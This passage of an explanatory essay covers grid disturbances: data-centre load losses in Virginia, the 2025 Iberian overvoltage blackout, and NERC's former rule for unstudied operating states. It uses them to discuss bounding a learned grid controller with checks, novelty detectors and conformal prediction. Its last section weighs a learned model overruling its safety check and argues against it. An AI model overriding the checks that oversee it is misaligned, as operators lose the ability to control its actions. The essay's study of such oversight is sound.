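The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. Disconnecting after repeated dips is a sensible rule for a single data centre, because the dips may mean that its supply is about to fail. But the rule did not account for dips caused by the line's automatic reconnection, or for many data centres counting the same dips and disconnecting at the same time.

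The immediate harm was small. Frequency rose to 60.047 hertz, and operators disconnected capacitors to bring down the voltage, which had reached 107% of nominal. NERC points out that engineers had planned the grid for sudden losses of generation, not for losses of demand on this scale. A check built on those plans would not have covered such a loss of demand either.

In January 2025 NERC advised grid companies to request models of how large customers respond to faults, study the possible loss of demand, and account for it when configuring automatic reconnection. The advice was not binding. A similar loss of about 1,500 megawatts followed in February 2025.

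On 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure on another 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia led to the largest loss yet. PJM reports that 2,970 megawatts of data-centre demand disconnected first. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the sum of those two figures. Its preliminary account describes one fault, not a series of failed reconnections, so changing the counting rule alone might not have prevented the event.

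Six days earlier, FERC had ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards for such customers by the end of 2026. These standards will not yet require data centres to stay connected through voltage dips. PJM expects that requirement in 2027, about three years after the first event.

### The Iberian blackout, 2025

The blackout of 28 April 2025 affected all of mainland Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes it in *28 April 2025 Blackout* as the most severe on the European power system in over 20 years. It was also the first caused by a cascade of excessive voltage.

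In the final stage, according to the slides for ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), generators producing 355 megawatts disconnected around Granada at 12:32:57. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 megawatts in several provinces a second after that. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the Granada disconnection, Spain had lost all its alternating-current links to France and Morocco.

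Power plants can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. Many Spanish wind and solar plants operated at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed proportional to their output. A plant that absorbs 20 megavars at 100 megawatts absorbs only 10 megavars at 50 megawatts, even if the voltage is already too high. A disconnected plant absorbs none, so each disconnection raised the voltage and made another more likely.

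Other rules gave little protection. Conventional plants had to match their reactive power targets at least 75% of the time, but no rule specified how quickly they had to respond, and missing the targets had no financial consequences. Staff connected the reactors by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and staff had no time to connect the rest.

The voltage limits also left too little margin. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network, while Portugal's limit was 420. Spanish generators were allowed to disconnect at 435 or 440 kilovolts, according to Meyer-Tien, in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*. A network could therefore comply with the limit while its generators were about to disconnect.

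Automatic load shedding, the last line of defence against a shortage of generation, activated in Spain and Portugal but could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. The Spanish government's investigation found that the load shedding may have made things worse, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*.

A transmission line both produces and absorbs reactive power, and the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current. Suppose a line produces 100 megavars and absorbs 160 at full load, for a net absorption of 60. If disconnecting customers halves the current, the line absorbs only 40 megavars and produces a net 60, which raises the voltage. The load-shedding rule's designers had planned for a shortage of power, but here the rule also reduced the load on lines whose voltage was already too high.

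Earlier that day, steps that were each safe had together produced a dangerous state. Operators had damped power swings between Spain and the rest of Europe with measures that raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. They had also had to disconnect reactors because the voltage was low during the swings, and they did not reconnect all of the reactors in time.

The blackout is only partly an example of missing rules, because better compliance with existing ones might have slowed the cascade. ENTSO-E found that many protection settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. The Spanish investigation reported that some plants disconnected before the voltage exceeded the legal limits.

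In June 2025, Spain changed its operating procedure so that renewable plants could help control the voltage, according to PV Tech's *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout*. ENTSO-E's panel also recommended updating the automatic defence plans to handle rapid voltage changes. Digital Substation reports that Spain had too few fast, synchronised meters to fully reconstruct the swings before the blackout.

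### Wider margins and narrower authority

A wider margin can protect against a cause nobody foresaw, as long as the danger shows up in a quantity the rules already limit. If Spain had used Portugal's limit of 420 kilovolts, the highest permitted voltage would have been at least 15 kilovolts below the lowest voltage at which generators could disconnect. Keeping the voltage that low would have required more reactors or more generators able to absorb reactive power.

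The inverters needed a time delay rather than a lower frequency limit. A larger shift in the wave produces a larger error in the reading, so lowering the limit from 57 to 56 hertz would not have been reliable. The five-second delay works for any brief false reading, whatever its size. However, adding a margin to a transmission line, either in its limit or in time, would not have kept Virginia's data centres connected.

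A utility can also restrict the learned model to tested conditions. For example, it might let the model act only while demand, voltage, solar output and the number of lines out of service are all within the tested ranges. If any of them goes outside its range, the fallback controller takes over.

Requiring every quantity to be within its tested range before the model can be used becomes impractical as the number of quantities grows. Suppose each quantity is in range 95% of the time and they vary independently. Ten quantities would all be in range about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and 50 would all be in range about 8% of the time. Real quantities tend to vary together, so the model would be available more often than this, but the utility would still be tempted to widen the ranges. Wider ranges would also admit untested combinations, such as low demand together with high solar output and two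 missing lines.

Restricting the model also relies on the fallback working under the new conditions. The burst main in the tank example showed that a fallback can depend on the same assumptions as the controller it replaces.

### Detecting unfamiliar states

A detector can look for unusual combinations directly. One common method measures how far the present state is from the training data and allows for quantities that usually move together. For two quantities, let z₁ and z₂ be their distances from average in standard deviations, and let r be the correlation between them. The squared distance is

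D² = (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²).

Suppose a town's demand and the flow on the line that supplies it have a correlation of 0.9. On a cold evening, both may be two standard deviations above average, which gives a squared Mahalanobis distance (D²) of about 4.2. If demand is two standard deviations above average while the flow is two below, D² is 80. With a threshold of 9.2, the detector flags only the second case. That threshold flags about 1% of ordinary states if the data follow a normal distribution.

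That second case could come from a faulty meter, an open line or a new power station in the town. The detector can't distinguish between these causes, and an unfamiliar state may be harmless. In a real network, the detector would also have to compare thousands of quantities, some of them missing.

A dangerous state can also look familiar. Just before the lightning arrester failed in Virginia, a detector reading flows and voltages would probably have found nothing relevant, because the unusual feature was a setting in customers' equipment. A detector might have been more useful in Spain, where the first significant voltage variations began at 10:30, two hours before the blackout. But engineers would need to count how often similar variations passed without harm to know whether an alarm then would have helped.

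Zheng and colleagues propose that each component should state the conditions under which its output is reliable. If a sensor fails, the data become inconsistent or the uncertainty grows too large, the component should report "unknown" instead of passing on its best estimate. The proposal comes from a research agenda, not from results on a power network. Reporting "unknown" would help a check most where a program now fills a gap with an estimate that looks like a measurement.

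### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a range of error to a learned model's predictions, based on its errors in earlier cases. Suppose a model predicts the highest line loading after an action. Engineers compare its predictions with the correct values in n cases that were not part of its training, and sort the errors by size. For a permitted failure rate α, they choose the error at position

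k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 cases and a permitted failure rate of 5%, the method uses the 95th smallest error. If that error is 0.04, the method adds a margin of 0.04 on either side of each new prediction. A predicted loading of 0.93 could then be as high as 0.97, which would pass a threshold of 0.98. A predicted loading of 0.95 could be as high as 0.99, so the check would reject the proposal.

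The method requires no assumptions about how the model works or how its errors are distributed. The ranges will contain the correct value at least 95% of the time on average, provided that the new case comes from the same conditions as the earlier ones. The utility cannot assume this when conditions are new.

The average can also hide the states that matter most. Suppose 99% of decisions occur in familiar states, where the range is correct 96% of the time, and 1% in novel states, where it is always wrong. The overall success rate is

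0.99 × 0.96 + 0.01 × 0 = 95.04%.

The method meets its 95% guarantee even though it fails in every novel state. Zheng and colleagues point to newer versions whose ranges vary with the state. These ranges can be wider in difficult conditions, but only if the earlier cases include such conditions.

A 5% failure rate is also high for control. At one decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, about 14 of the model's ranges could be wrong each day. Most of those errors would not cause an overload, but the range is better suited to deciding when to run a full power flow than to replacing one.

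### The cost of false alarms

Detectors of novel conditions look for very rare events. A system that makes 288 decisions a day makes 105,120 a year. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, it produces about 1,050 false alarms, or almost three a day. If two novel conditions occur that year and the detector catches both, only about one alarm in 500 is real.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
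|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,051 | about 1 in 500 |
| 0.1% | 105 | 1 in 54 |
| 0.01% | 11 | 1 in 6 |
| 0.002% | 2 | 1 in 2 |

Even showing that a detector has the lowest false-alarm rate in the table would take about 150,000 decisions without a false alarm, or 17 months. A less sensitive detector produces fewer false alarms but is more likely to miss one of the two real events.

Requiring three alarms in a row would cut a 1% false-alarm rate to about one false alarm in ten years if false alarms were independent. They usually aren't, because an unusual but harmless state, such as low demand on a public holiday, can last all day. Waiting for the third alarm also adds ten minutes, which is too long when a cascade lasts 24 seconds.

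The disruption from a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. If each alarm moves control to the fallback for an hour, 1,051 alarms take up about 12% of the year, assuming none overlap. If each requires ten minutes of an operator's time, they take about 175 hours. A less disruptive response would be to widen the check's margins temporarily, simulate further ahead, and call the operator only if the condition persists or a limit is close.

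A real alarm may also arrive during a major disturbance, which Cassiadoro and colleagues note can set off hundreds or even thousands of alarms in a control room. A message that the state is unfamiliar could easily get lost among them, so the system should act on that message without waiting for someone to read it.

### NERC's rule for unknown states

North American operators once had a binding rule for conditions that nobody had studied. NERC's standard TOP-004-2 defined an unknown operating state as one "for which valid operating limits have not been determined". An operator who entered such a state had to treat it as an emergency and return to proven limits within 30 minutes.

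The rule requires operators to leave any state that nobody has studied, so it does not have to describe the danger. A check could apply the same principle by blocking the model from acting when the state estimator has failed or no study covers the present layout.

In 2013 NERC proposed removing the rule. It argued that unknown states "cannot exist" because operators had determined valid limits for all their facilities (FERC, *Monitoring System Conditions*, 2013). FERC disagreed, noting that an operator can have valid limits for every line and still not know that a flow has exceeded one, or can lose the meters and programs needed to assess the network.

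FERC's example was the 2011 blackout in the American Southwest. The Lower Colorado office of the Western Area Power Administration had lost its real-time N-1 studies and did not ask its reliability coordinator for help. MISO was in a similar position in 2003, when its state estimator was not working. FERC called the rule and two other requirements "the bedrock core of real-time operating rules and practices".

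NERC withdrew the proposal and submitted revised standards in March 2015. The *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation for Approval* (2015) still listed TOP-004-2 for retirement, with a new version of TOP-001 among the replacements. FERC approved the revised standards that November, according to the Federal Register's *Transmission Operations Reliability Standards and Interconnection Reliability Operations and Coordination Reliability Standards* (2015).

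The old rule required operators to leave an unstudied state. The new set relies more on regular assessment, which is meant to ensure that someone studies such states. *Standard IRO-008-2* requires reliability coordinators to ensure that someone assesses the network in real time at least once every 30 minutes. Coordinators already had a similar duty under the previous version.

Regular assessment is more useful when the tools work, because operators can find out whether an unfamiliar state is dangerous, but the old rule gave a clearer instruction when the tools failed. A utility could combine the two for a learned model by requiring a recent successful assessment before each action and suspending the model's authority when there isn't one.

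Neither rule would have been enough in the three disturbances, because the inverters reacted within milliseconds and the final Iberian cascade took less than half a minute. The Iberian blackout also exposed a weakness in NERC's 2013 argument, one that FERC's objection did not cover. Operators can know that the network is within the limit for every piece of equipment without anyone having studied how the equipment will react together.

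### Should the model overrule a rule?

A learned model might do better by ignoring a rule that is wrong in a novel condition. A controller that compared several sources could have detected that the frequency in California was close to 60 hertz and kept the inverters connected. Following the rules can also be more dangerous than breaking one when they forbid every useful action.

The learned model is also least reliable in conditions the rules did not foresee. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, a plain neural network became far less accurate when demand and operating limits changed. A model can be confident and wrong, so its confidence is not a safe reason to give it more authority.

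Suppose the check issues 1,000 vetoes in unfamiliar states, of which 20 are based on a rule that is wrong in that state. The model recognises 18 of those, but it also mistakes 5% of the other 980 vetoes for errors. If it may overrule the check, it makes 18 helpful decisions and 49 harmful ones. This pays off only if following a wrong rule causes at least

49 / 18 = 2.7

times as much harm, on average, as breaking a correct one. The figures are invented, and a utility could not measure the real ones with any confidence, because it would have too few novel conditions to learn from.

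An override also removes the check's main advantage. The check is meant to stop a bad proposal even when the model assigns it high confidence. If the model can override the rules in unfamiliar states, a faulty sensor that makes an ordinary state look unfamiliar can both cause a bad proposal and disable the check.

A learned model probably would not have prevented the blackout in Spain either. Europe had never had a cascade like it, so the model could only have learned about it in a simulator. If the simulator's developers had assumed that plants followed the required protection settings, they would have simulated many of them incorrectly. The model would then have learned to rely on generators that were about to disconnect.

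It is safer to let the model propose an exception and let someone else decide. If there is time, the system can show the operator the rule, the simulated result of breaking it and the result of obeying it. If there isn't, it can use only exceptions that engineers have approved in advance. For example, engineers could change a load-shedding scheme to check voltage as well as frequency before disconnecting customers.

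The model can also help engineers find bad rules without the power to break them. The utility can record every veto that the model would have overruled and test those cases later in a more detailed simulation. If the same rule repeatedly blocks actions that would have helped, engineers can change it for everyone after the usual review. Updating a central check should be much faster than replacing settings in thousands of inverters or persuading data-centre owners to change theirs.
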